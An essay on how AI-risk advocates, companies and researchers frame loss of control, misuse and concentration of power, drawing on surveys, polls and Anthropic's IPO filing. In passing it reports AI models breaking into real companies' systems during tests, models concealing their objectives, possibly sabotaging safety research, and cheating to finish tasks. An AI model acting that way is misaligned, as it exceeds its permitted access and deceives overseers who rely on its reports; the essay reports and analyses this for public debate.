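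The institute's main texts for general readers follow this plan. In *The Problem*, MIRI calls extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Nate Soares's 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The word "Anyone" means that the danger does not depend on who builds superintelligence. Misuse and concentration of power, by contrast, are dangerous because of who has the AI, so somebody worried about them might feel safer if a responsible democracy got there first.

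Readers who disagree with MIRI complain that it is overconfident, not that it holds back. An early commenter on MIRI's strategy put the chance of doom this century below 20 percent, and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80. He thought it premature to shut down a whole field on the basis of analogies. He also objected that MIRI makes hardly any predictions that others could check before the catastrophe. Another commenter replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without being able to predict the weather two months ahead. A third said that climate scientists do at least predict the climate of 2040. This last point seems right, and it is a problem for MIRI's argument. But it isn't evidence of neglect by Soares's standard, because MIRI says exactly what it believes.

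### Voters

In the spring of 2026, a volunteer for Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York, talked to passers-by about losing control of AI. The volunteer, who had canvassed for about 160 hours for various campaigns, reports in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* that no other issue had ever worked so well. About 90 percent of the voters stayed for the whole conversation. The volunteer had success with phrases like "we could lose control over it" and the labs "don't even know how it works", and did not ask anyone to agree that extinction was a bigger worry than unemployment.

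It isn't clear what the voters were agreeing to. One commenter argued that most people who dislike AI dislike what companies, employers and governments do with it, and that AI is already out of their control in that sense. A voter who agrees with the phrase "lose control" may be thinking of their employer. The commenter compared this misunderstanding to UFO enthusiasts hearing astronomers complain about "the UFO problem" and concluding that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. Another commenter, however, had heard ordinary people ask both whether AI would take their jobs and whether it would take over the world, though they took the first question more seriously.

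The volunteer was not much troubled by this, and replied that political allies need only want the same thing. That is a fair description of how coalitions work, but it means a campaigner can use the term "loss of control" without anybody learning what it refers to. *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* also found, in a door-to-door survey, that voters were receptive to candidates who would regulate AI, but it warns that people who answer the door to a surveyor are not typical.

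Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the political advocacy group Humans First, puts concentration of power first among the three risks. He told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that talk of extinction among rich men in San Francisco will not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues "symptoms". The underlying problem, in his view, is unaccountable billionaires who want to gather enormous power in their companies.

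He also thinks that people who fear extinction are looking at the same underlying problem from another angle. This is only partly true. Unaccountable executives may well be more likely to race ahead and lose control of what they build. But a company owned by its workers, answerable to parliament and fair to everyone could still build a superintelligence with the wrong aims. A law that broke up the largest AI companies might satisfy McCoy's supporters without addressing MIRI's fear.

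John Sherman, who runs two groups that explain extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". By side roads, he means talking to parents about their children and to neighbours about data centres. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that if a movement is built this way, its more popular demands will push extinction out of whatever law eventually passes.

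It is hard to say whether Sherman is holding back. He talks to some audiences about things that worry him less than extinction does, which is what Soares objects to. But he openly told a journalist that he does this. Someone who meets him at a public meeting about a data centre may still not learn that extinction worries him more.

### Security officials

People who want the attention of security officials have a reason to begin with misuse. These officials already deal with biological weapons and hacking, so an adviser can describe AI as a new means of developing such weapons or hacking without using unfamiliar terms. Carter Musheno has observed that policymakers know more about misuse than about misalignment. That could be because advisers have begun with misuse for years, or because misuse is easier to understand.

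Much of this advice is given in private, so there is little direct evidence of what officials hear. Soares offers some evidence that they would be willing to hear more. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and the seventh had no time. The group was small and Soares chose whom to ask, but he had expected a much worse response. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some of those who did praised the book privately.

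### Investors and educated readers

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. In it, the company tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company ties these risks to AI that people misuse, weaponize or allow to operate with high autonomy. Misuse is listed before loss of control, but the order is weak evidence of the company's priorities.

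The prospectus is specific about loss of control. Anthropic warns that misaligned models might take harmful actions "independently and at scale". Its models now do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to tell how well aligned they are. On misuse, the prospectus describes cyberattacks that have already happened and says that misuse in biology could do greater harm.

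Anthropic also mentions concentration of power, within countries and between them, and is concerned about surveillance by authoritarian governments. It is less clear about whether investors should worry about Anthropic's own power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust meant to oversee them.

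Journalists emphasized the length of the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing, but every company has to list its risks, and lawyers have little reason to leave any out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. A draft from September had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words to list its risks.

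Mowshowitz read the document closely and thought it downplayed the danger "quite a lot". He found that existential risk comes up only briefly and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. An investor might want to know whether the chance is 25 percent or one in a million, and the word "could" is accurate for both.

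The hedging in Anthropic's prospectus resembles the careful phrasing that Jacob Coxon complained about seven weeks earlier. But lawyers routinely hedge prospectuses, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic was afraid of seeming extreme.

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Mills reports Anthropic's assurance that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. In a technical assessment in September, Anthropic had judged the same behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. Both accounts can be true, but readers will probably infer an accident from the assurance alone and a fault in the model from the assessment alone.

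Amodei has been more direct when writing for the educated public. In September he published an essay of nearly 4,000 words that called for "pacing the frontier", and his warning that weekend about a swarm of AI agents put loss of control first. He may have been sincere even though Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay, because someone can want the whole industry to slow down and still think it useless to slow down alone. On 30 November, in a second essay, he announced that Anthropic had after all delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

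| Audience | Example | What comes first | Is loss of control explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British lawmakers | ControlAI's statement | Extinction, with no cause given | No |
| Canadian lawmakers | ControlAI's statement | Threats to national security from AI acting by itself | Yes |
| General readers | MIRI's strategy and book | Loss of control | Yes |
| Voters | The canvasser for Bores | Loss of control | Yes, but voters may understand something else |
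| Voters and protesters | Humans First | Jobs and fairness, then concentration of power | No |
| Security officials | Advisers' private briefings | Probably misuse | Rarely, if Soares is right |
| Investors | Anthropic's prospectus | Misuse, by a little | Yes |
| Educated public | Amodei's September essay | Loss of control | Yes |

People discuss loss of control openly in 2026, and most of the speakers in the table mention it to at least one audience. The accusation that people have held back is mainly about earlier years and what they say to those with the power to act.

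### Testimony from people who heard both versions

Reporting by Axios gives some support to Coxon's remark that senior people "couch their phrasing in the press". Its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the AI companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked".

The suspicion that the warnings are marketing is nearly the opposite of the charge that advocates have held back. People who exaggerate for gain should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon describes people who do the reverse. If he is right, the marketing theory is wrong about those people, though readers have to take his word for what he heard.

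Others had noticed the same gap earlier. MIRI wrote in 2024 that many people at more cautious organisations agreed with it in private but gave "the watered-down version" in public. A survey that year asked 17 prominent specialists in AI safety what mistakes the field was making. Six thought it could communicate better with the wider world, but they disagreed on how, with some finding the field too extreme and others too conciliatory. A reader of the survey also thought it was too conciliatory, and complained that some people tried so hard to look normal that they got everyone worried about AI-made bioweapons without believing that this was the most plausible or concerning threat. The reader blamed a fear of looking silly, but thought that things were already improving.

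Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests held back a fear about AI that the official already had. Soares encouraged them to speak their minds, but the boldest thing anyone said was that future systems might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that he feared a self-improving superintelligence would wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

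Soares knows that one dinner proves little. People have told him that politicians probably just say what they think their supporters want to hear, and an official dining with Soares could easily guess what he wanted to hear.

### Whether plain speaking works

Soares thinks that speakers who sound embarrassed when they mention extinction teach their listeners that the subject is embarrassing. He isn't asking people to be rude or to feign certainty, and a speaker who puts the risk at 25 percent can still say plainly that the race to superintelligence is reckless.

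Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. They were not, the legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares concluded that politicians had never understood its purpose. Senator Ted Cruz complained that regulation would put America behind China, and J. D. Vance that it would entrench the big technology companies. Neither objection makes much sense as a reply to a warning that everyone is about to die. Soares thinks that asking only for annual reports made the fear of extinction even harder to take seriously.

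Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. One commenter asked him who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, arguing that the AI companies and their investors surely would not. Soares answered that he had thought at the time that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he said hindsight might be affecting his memory. So he and his friend wanted different things from the bill, and may not have disagreed much about its chances.

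The right advice on how bluntly to speak may also have changed. A commenter who helped write a report, mostly in 2023, recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to words such as "extinction" and even "AGI". He thought bluntness could backfire then but no longer did by 2025. Another commenter attributed the change in Washington almost entirely to better AI. If they are right, some of the people Soares calls cowardly were only slow to notice that bluntness had stopped backfiring. Cruz, for one, had changed his tone by September 2026.

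### The dispute over ControlAI's record

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers, makes the most sweeping accusation. In a February 2026 essay, he argued that the AI safety community had spent a decade finding reasons not to tell the public and politicians about extinction. He attributes this to a process he calls the Spectre rather than to a conspiracy. In his account, fear of seeming extreme, a taste for clever plans and friendships with people at AI companies repeatedly lead people in the community to choose alternatives to speaking plainly. Each alternative is easy to defend by itself, but he argues that they all avoid the subject of extinction.

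He thinks these organisations misunderstand the obstacles they face, because they worry about how to persuade lawmakers when most lawmakers have never heard of the problem. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest step, because people already care about staying alive. It is harder to get a lawmaker's attention, explain the risk, and then find something useful that one lawmaker can do.

Alfour says that experts warned ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and that some advised it to focus on "current issues". ControlAI ignored this advice. In just over a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence.

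ControlAI had not always been so direct. Alfour admits that it first ran a series of short campaigns to get its funding going, including one against deepfakes. A critic called that campaign misleading, said its statistics were cherry-picked, and guessed that ControlAI's real motive had been to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and defended the harms it described, such as fraud and fake pornography of real people. Someone can believe that deepfakes are bad and also that they are a useful way to start a campaign about something else. ControlAI now accuses others of changing the subject, but it had itself talked about a different subject while it looked for money, and Alfour presents this experience as inside knowledge of the temptation to do so.

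Another critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters, or about 5 percent of its 650 MPs. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots that imitate friends and therapists. Perhaps a few dozen MPs will sign most things that are critical of AI. The critic also looked up five of the MPs at random. One had given a speech about superintelligence. For the others, he found either nothing about AI or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate.

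Alfour replied that he had been showing that the experts were wrong about what politicians could bear to hear, not writing a report on ControlAI's effectiveness. Thirty-five MPs are more than enough to show the experts were wrong, and arguably five would be too.

But the signatures support a narrower conclusion than he draws. The British statement attributes the concern about extinction to other people and never mentions AI escaping control. Its signatories showed that politicians can safely sign a statement containing the words "extinction" and "superintelligent", but not that they can safely say machines may take over.

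lgonza and a co-author later tried to judge whether ControlAI's results were impressive. By 5 May 2026 the group had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster. Of the politicians who met its staff and were not already supporters, about 48.5 percent signed. The authors compared this with eight other British campaigns and put ControlAI at or near the top for speed. They disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft.

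By their figures, ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, roughly twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won over 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. But only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs, and counting MPs alone, both campaigns gained about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in its first year. Matching a climate campaign is still a respectable result, since ControlAI had about three people doing this work and almost no MP had heard of its subject.

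Signing a statement also commits a politician to little. One commenter distinguished fake political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from real ones, such as passing a law that will cost companies a lot of money, and suspected that politicians need to be persuaded only to take the real ones. Alfour wants to lead lawmakers through a series of public steps, each harder than the last. Sobel's amendment and bill are later steps in such a series. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with British ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025, according to lgonza, while ControlAI had about one.

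### What testimony can show about motives

The most convincing part of the testimony is that people in the field advised one another to tone things down. MIRI's communications manager, the commenter who worked on the 2023 report and Alfour all describe pressure they experienced themselves. All three disliked it and may remember it as worse than it was, but it would be odd if they had all made it up.

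Some people also admit to having held back. The forum editor who chose to feature Soares's essay wrote that they had been more cautious about sharing their views than now seemed wise, partly because of the prevailing advice. Another commenter, who thinks extinction less likely than Soares does, said he had sometimes made a halt to AI development sound naive without adding that he would love to see one if it could be done well. These people know their own motives better than anyone else does, but they are only a handful who chose to comment on an essay in praise of candour, so their comments don't show how common the habit was.

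The claims Coxon, Soares and MIRI make about other people are weaker evidence. Each says "many" or something like it, and none can say out of how many. They can report that someone sounded more worried in private, but they can only guess why. People sometimes say things in casual conversation that they would not defend as a considered estimate, or agree out of politeness with a host who expects catastrophe.

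People can also have respectable reasons to talk about something other than loss of control. Many stress bioweapons or tyranny because they think those are the bigger dangers. Daron Acemoglu, for example, stresses the misuse of AI by its owners for this reason. An adviser to a biodefence office talks about pathogens because that is the office's job. The commenter who regretted making a halt sound naive still would not simply demand one, because he could imagine many ways for it to go badly. He compared it with the Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but were unhappy with what followed. Another reader believed the argument for extinction but was unenthusiastic about a ban because he hated the surveillance it might require.

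Some advocates have also held back because they feared the consequences of speaking out. According to Transformer, people in the field long avoided publicity because they thought that talk of immensely powerful AI might start a race to build it. The worry had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a warning about the danger, helped inspire OpenAI. More recently, some have worried about violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a young man who had reportedly written about existential risk online. The Center for AI Safety had parted with Sherman within weeks of hiring him, after clips emerged in which he called burning down the labs a "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the words. Speakers who choose milder language with these episodes in mind may still fully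 agree with MIRI's argument.

Anonymous surveys, unlike anecdotes, could help estimate how many advocates play down loss of control in public. Suppose that 40 of 100 advocates say anonymously that loss of control is the greatest danger, but only 25 of the same 100 put it first in public. Then at least 15 of them lead with something they think matters less. The survey would not show which 15, or whether they did so out of cowardice, out of tact, or because they were addressing a particular audience, such as a biodefence office.

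## What specialists prioritise and where their effort goes

In February 2026 some leaders in existential risk work answered a survey about where their field should put its resources. They were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people who work on AI safety belong to it. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. A large majority wanted more work on concentration of power, while opinion leaned very slightly towards less work on AI takeover.

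### What the organisers asked

Respondents rated whether the community should direct more or less resources, "on the current margin", towards each of several risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, the extreme case of concentration of power, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents said "more" or "much more". Work on making the future good, as opposed to merely preventing disaster, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

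That last figure, an average of −0.14 across 59 people, is small. It is what the organisers would have got if eight people had said "less" and the other 51 had wanted no change. Answers also varied with when respondents expected AGI, which the organisers defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. One plausible reason is that people who expect AGI by 2032 doubt that anyone will learn to align it in time.

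Respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. They gave a single number for all causes together, and none of the published questions asked which risk is the largest. One respondent expected most of the danger to come from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

A question about the margin concerns where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go. Someone who thinks loss of control is the greatest danger can still want the next researcher to work on something else, if hundreds of people are already working on it. One respondent wrote that all the risks deserved much more support and that their answers mostly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another chose "more" for human takeover partly because it might be "more legible to politicians and the public", a reason unrelated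 to how likely human takeover is.

### Who was invited and what they had read

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to the way the organisers presented the results. He said they invited people partly because those people shared a cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of that cluster's central figures, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. Several widely read memos had argued for prioritising AI-enabled human takeover. Kulveit guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

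Kulveit also found the question confusing. Some people may have wanted the whole field to grow and answered "more" to everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, and they would naturally take resources from the risk that already had the most, so he was not surprised by the −0.14.

Richard Ngo said a fair sample would include five groups with distinct views: MIRI and its sympathisers, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, people at Anthropic, and a loose group, including himself and Kulveit, interested in the social and political side of safety. His larger complaint was that any gathering of this size mixes a few real intellectual leaders with many people who are not. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's fiercest critics of the consensus, and expected the summit to score middling. An attendee replied that about two and a half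 of the five groups were decently represented.

The organiser who replied to Kulveit accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, and that some people took the survey after reading the agenda and the memos. But attendees' votes soon replaced the organisers' choices in deciding which memos were prominent, and attendees voted heavily for memos about the dangers of aligned AI. Some of the memos promoted at the start did worse. The organiser also thought many people had probably taken the survey before reading much, but did not have the full data.

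The votes suggest that attendees were genuinely interested in concentration of power, and the organisers could test whether the memos influenced answers by comparing early responses with late ones. Neither the votes nor that comparison would correct for who was invited. The survey is decent evidence about one influential part of the field, but people who share MIRI's views might well have answered differently.

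### MacAskill's ranking and his ratio

William MacAskill ran a smaller survey at the same summit and reported it in his reply to Hutchinson. He asked people to rank nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. He combined the 16 responses with a Borda count, which gives an area more points the higher each person ranks it. Concentration of power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. Biological risks, the area closest to misuse, came fifth.

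MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that the respondents were probably not typical even of the attendees. Some of them may also have answered the larger survey, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The ranking doesn't show whether first place was a narrow win. Like the organisers, he asked which area the next person should work in.

He also estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into AI-enabled concentration of power. He sees the recent interest in concentration of power partly as a correction.

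A simple model shows how much depends on this ratio. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people who work on a risk removes the same share of the original danger. The benefit from one more person is then proportional to the danger divided by the number already at work:

value of the next person ∝ danger ÷ people already working on it

Under this assumption, if loss of control gets N times as much effort as concentration of power, the next person should work on concentration of power unless loss of control is more than N times as dangerous. The table applies the model to the optimist and the pessimist from the earlier example, and to someone who puts the chance of loss of control at 90 percent.

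| | Danger from loss of control, as a multiple of danger from tyranny | Where the next person should go if effort is 10 to 1 | Where the next person should go if effort is 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (2% chance of losing control) | 0.14 | Concentration of power | Concentration of power |
| Pessimist (20%) | 1.7 | Concentration of power | Concentration of power |
| Near-certain pessimist (90%) | 60 | Loss of control | Concentration of power |

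The ordinary pessimist thinks loss of control is the larger danger but would still have voted for more work on human takeover. Even the near-certain pessimist might have done so, if the true ratio is close to the top of MacAskill's range. The scores of +0.78 for human takeover and −0.14 for loss of control therefore fit almost any view about which risk is worse.

The model assumes that people can make equally good progress on both problems. That may be wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, so few people have tried anything against AI-enabled concentration of power that nobody knows yet what works. If the first dozen people in a new field mostly find out what doesn't work, the model overestimates what one more person there would achieve.

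### Counting the people

MacAskill did not show how he arrived at his ratio, but headcounts allow a rough check. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 of them did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects.

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people work on concentration of power, with fewer full time. A member of EuroSafeAI, which works on the problem, put the full-time number in 2026 at "perhaps a dozen" and named only two other groups as doing much of the work, Forethought and Formation Research. The headcount lists 8 people at Forethought and 2 at Formation Research.

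Dividing 1,100 by a dozen gives a ratio of about 90 to 1, and dividing it by three dozen gives about 30 to 1. But many of the 1,100 do not work on loss of control. Some of the technical researchers, for example, study jailbreaks, which matter at least as much for misuse. If only half the total effort concerns loss of control, the ratios fall to about 45 to 1 and 15 to 1. All four ratios are within MacAskill's range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for it.

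The count of 1,100 has errors in both directions. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also includes 25 people from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though a member of the centre said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. An academic researcher thought the total was too low, because many people in universities work on AI safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Adding them would raise the ratio.

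The ratio of people working on AI safety to people working on concentration of power would be lower if concentration of power were defined more broadly. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in governments, courts, universities and campaign groups work against more moderate concentrations of power. The AI Now Institute, which contributes 15 people to the AI safety total, focuses largely on the power of big technology companies. Whether such people should count as working on concentration of power depends on whether, for example, a competition lawyer who blocks an ordinary merger also makes an AI-enabled tyranny less likely.

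Some work also helps against both risks. An alignment audit, in which investigators test a model for hidden aims, could catch an aim that arose by accident in training or one that an executive planted. Ngo would make a similar point about monitoring. So a ratio of 30 people to 1 doesn't mean society is 30 times better protected against loss of control.

Part of the gap is deliberate. 80,000 Hours thinks most people should, for now, keep concentration of power in mind but not work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Research on how a small group might seize control could give such a group ideas. If everyone thinks others are trying to grab power, some may try to get there first. Government oversight that stops a company from seizing power may make it easier for officials to seize it. Anyone who accepts this advice will think a few dozen people working on the problem is too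 few, but won't want that number to jump to a thousand right away.

### Following the money

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled concentration of power, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. By comparison, the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the British government's AI Security Institute, has raised £27 million and announced its first 60 grants, according to the institute. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in the field, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. That is 88 times the $4 million, but this compares most of Coefficient Giving's AI spending with a single grant round.

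Funders took more interest in concentration of power in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. Its twelve priority areas ranged from detecting AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person to designing a chain of command for autonomous weapons. Longview wanted applicants to focus on this problem rather than "adjacent issues like AI safety", but also to consider whether their work might make an AI takeover more likely.

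The largest sums that may have gone to the problem came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the software engineer Jaan Tallinn. Its main grant round in 2026 had a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. SFF said the Freedom Track would address threats to liberty, including concentrations of authority that perpetuate tyranny, and the Fairness Track would address wealth and power that benefit only a privileged few. It planned to spend $10–20 million on the Main Track and $2–4 million on each of the other two. According to Manifund, the Main Track ended up with $13.49 million, the Freedom Track with $31.22 million and the Fairness Track with $8.02 million.

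Evaluators in every SFF track could recommend any eligible application, so a grant from the Freedom Track may have paid for alignment research. Determining whether SFF now spends most of its money on concentration of power would require going through all 115 grants in the round.

Other big funders have different interests. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, and says the foundation's AI resilience programme focuses on biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people. The first two are mainly about misuse. Because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, it is perhaps less likely than other funders to support research into whether AI companies are becoming too powerful.

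### What specialists said in 2023

A few years earlier, loss of control was more clearly the leading worry among specialists. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked how AI might most plausibly cause an existential catastrophe. The most common answer was a takeover by misaligned AI. Seven experts accepted this scenario to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone, so the other eight may have had no strong view or may not have discussed it.

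Even then, the experts disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, pointed out that language models usually do what people mean. He thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5 percent, so she wanted powerful models to be open to everyone. Another expert considered the misuse of open models the main existential threat.

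The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, so fear of AI takeover was probably more common than the seven interviews suggest. The interviews also can't show whether views have changed since then, because the interviewer asked what was most likely to go wrong, while the summit's organisers asked where more resources should go. One person could have answered "misaligned AI" to the first question and "human takeover" to the second without changing their mind.

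### Why priorities shifted

Better evidence of a change comes from people who watched it happen, though they offer only impressions. Hutchinson wrote in May 2026 that a decade earlier longtermists had mostly worried about events that would kill everyone, and that they now worried much more often about dangers such as extreme concentration of power. Tobias Häberli, replying to the essay, agreed about the previous two years but remembered longtermists being unusually preoccupied with extinction just before that. If he is right, the shift is partly a return to older interests.

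Hutchinson suggests three changes in the world that could justify it. One is that alignment looks more promising. Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all, but a language model can usually work out what a person wants from a short, vague request. When models do go wrong, their reasons are often easy to follow, as when one cheats to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so each additional person adds less.

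The point about numbers is sound and uses the same reasoning as the table above, but the point about understanding is weaker. MIRI's argument is about what a system aims at, and a system can understand what people want while aiming at something else, as a con artist does. Hutchinson was also writing two months before the companies disclosed the break-ins.

She next suggests that the pace of AI progress so far, continuous and fairly fast, may carry the greatest risk of concentrating power. If AI went from useless to superintelligent in a few days, nobody would have time to plan how to use it to seize power. If progress took many decades, laws and institutions could adapt. At the current pace, a few ambitious people can see what is coming and prepare while governments are still catching up. This is a good argument for taking tyranny more seriously, but it doesn't make loss of control any less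 likely.

She also thought American government was in a worse state than people had expected when AI became this powerful. The federal government seemed unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers. Judging by the proposals in Congress, this hostility had softened somewhat by December. But giving the government power to block models would do little to reassure anyone worried mainly about the separation of powers.

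Other causes on her list could have changed people's minds without giving them better reasons. The struggle over OpenAI's board made the ambitions of AI executives vivid, even to people who already knew about them in theory. American politics became more divided, so protecting democracy felt urgent. As AI entered the mainstream, people who feared extinction gained allies who did not think about the very distant future. Many of these allies found concentration of power more plausible than extinction, which gave longtermists a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasise it.

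Hutchinson had herself moved somewhat towards prioritising concentration of power, but suspected she was partly following the mood around her. She still wasn't sure the two risks were of similar importance, mainly because she had a strong intuition that people can hardly ever predictably affect the very distant future. Her essay and both summit surveys predate the break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the mood may have changed again.

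### Plenty of research and little public speech

The need to win allies helps to explain why specialists said relatively little in public about loss of control, even though it received far more research than concentration of power. A researcher who studies how to catch a deceptive model writes for a few hundred others who already think the subject matters, while someone who wants a law passed has to start with something a senator or a trade union already partly believes.

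The people who work on AI risk are mostly not the people who tell the public about it. The organisations that the 2025 headcount classifies as advocacy groups employ the equivalent of 79 people, or about 7 percent of the 1,100 counted. Several of them, including MIRI and ControlAI, speak bluntly about loss of control. Even if the other 93 percent worked only on loss of control, newspaper readers might never hear about it.

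The summit's attendees seem to have thought the balance of effort was wrong. When the organisers asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, advocacy, policy, and relations between China and the United States were among the top choices. Only 15 percent of respondents chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options.

They were not necessarily asking for more advocacy about loss of control. By Soares's standard, an advocate who fears loss of control most but talks about tyrants because audiences receive that subject better is holding back, while one who talks about tyrants because she thinks alignment already has enough people is not. Both might give the same speeches and the same survey answers. Some advocates admit to having held back, so the first kind exists, but neither the headcounts nor the grants help show how many there are.

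The survey also asked about risks and kinds of work separately, so a respondent who thought the field had enough alignment researchers but far too few people warning the public about AI takeover could not express that in a single score. One respondent came close to expressing such a view in a comment, which asked for a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development and answered "much more" for it.

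## What the public believes

Most specialists in AI risk rarely address the public, yet most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When pollsters make them choose, more worry about what people will do with AI than about AI acting on its own. Hardly any rank AI among the political issues that matter most to them.

### People or machines

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans by telephone, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three percent of adults were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent), according to Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

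Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the question doesn't specify a cause. But the pollsters also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33 percent chose autonomous agents, and most of the rest had no opinion.

Even if everyone in that 33 percent was also among the 73 percent concerned about human survival, at least 40 percent of Americans were concerned about survival but did not think AI acting by itself was the greater danger. That is more than half of those concerned. Many of them may still have worried about AI acting by itself, but the 73 percent does not measure how many people mainly fear loss of control.

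The 52 percent also combines misuse with concentration of power, since "humans using AI" could mean a terrorist, or a president or company using AI to hold on to power. If Quinnipiac had offered these as separate answers, they would have split the 52 percent, and autonomous agents might have come first.

A poll earlier that month, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, although this was not their most common worry.

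### Why the figures range from 27 to 73 percent

Other polls in 2026 asked about human extinction and got much lower figures. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In March, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

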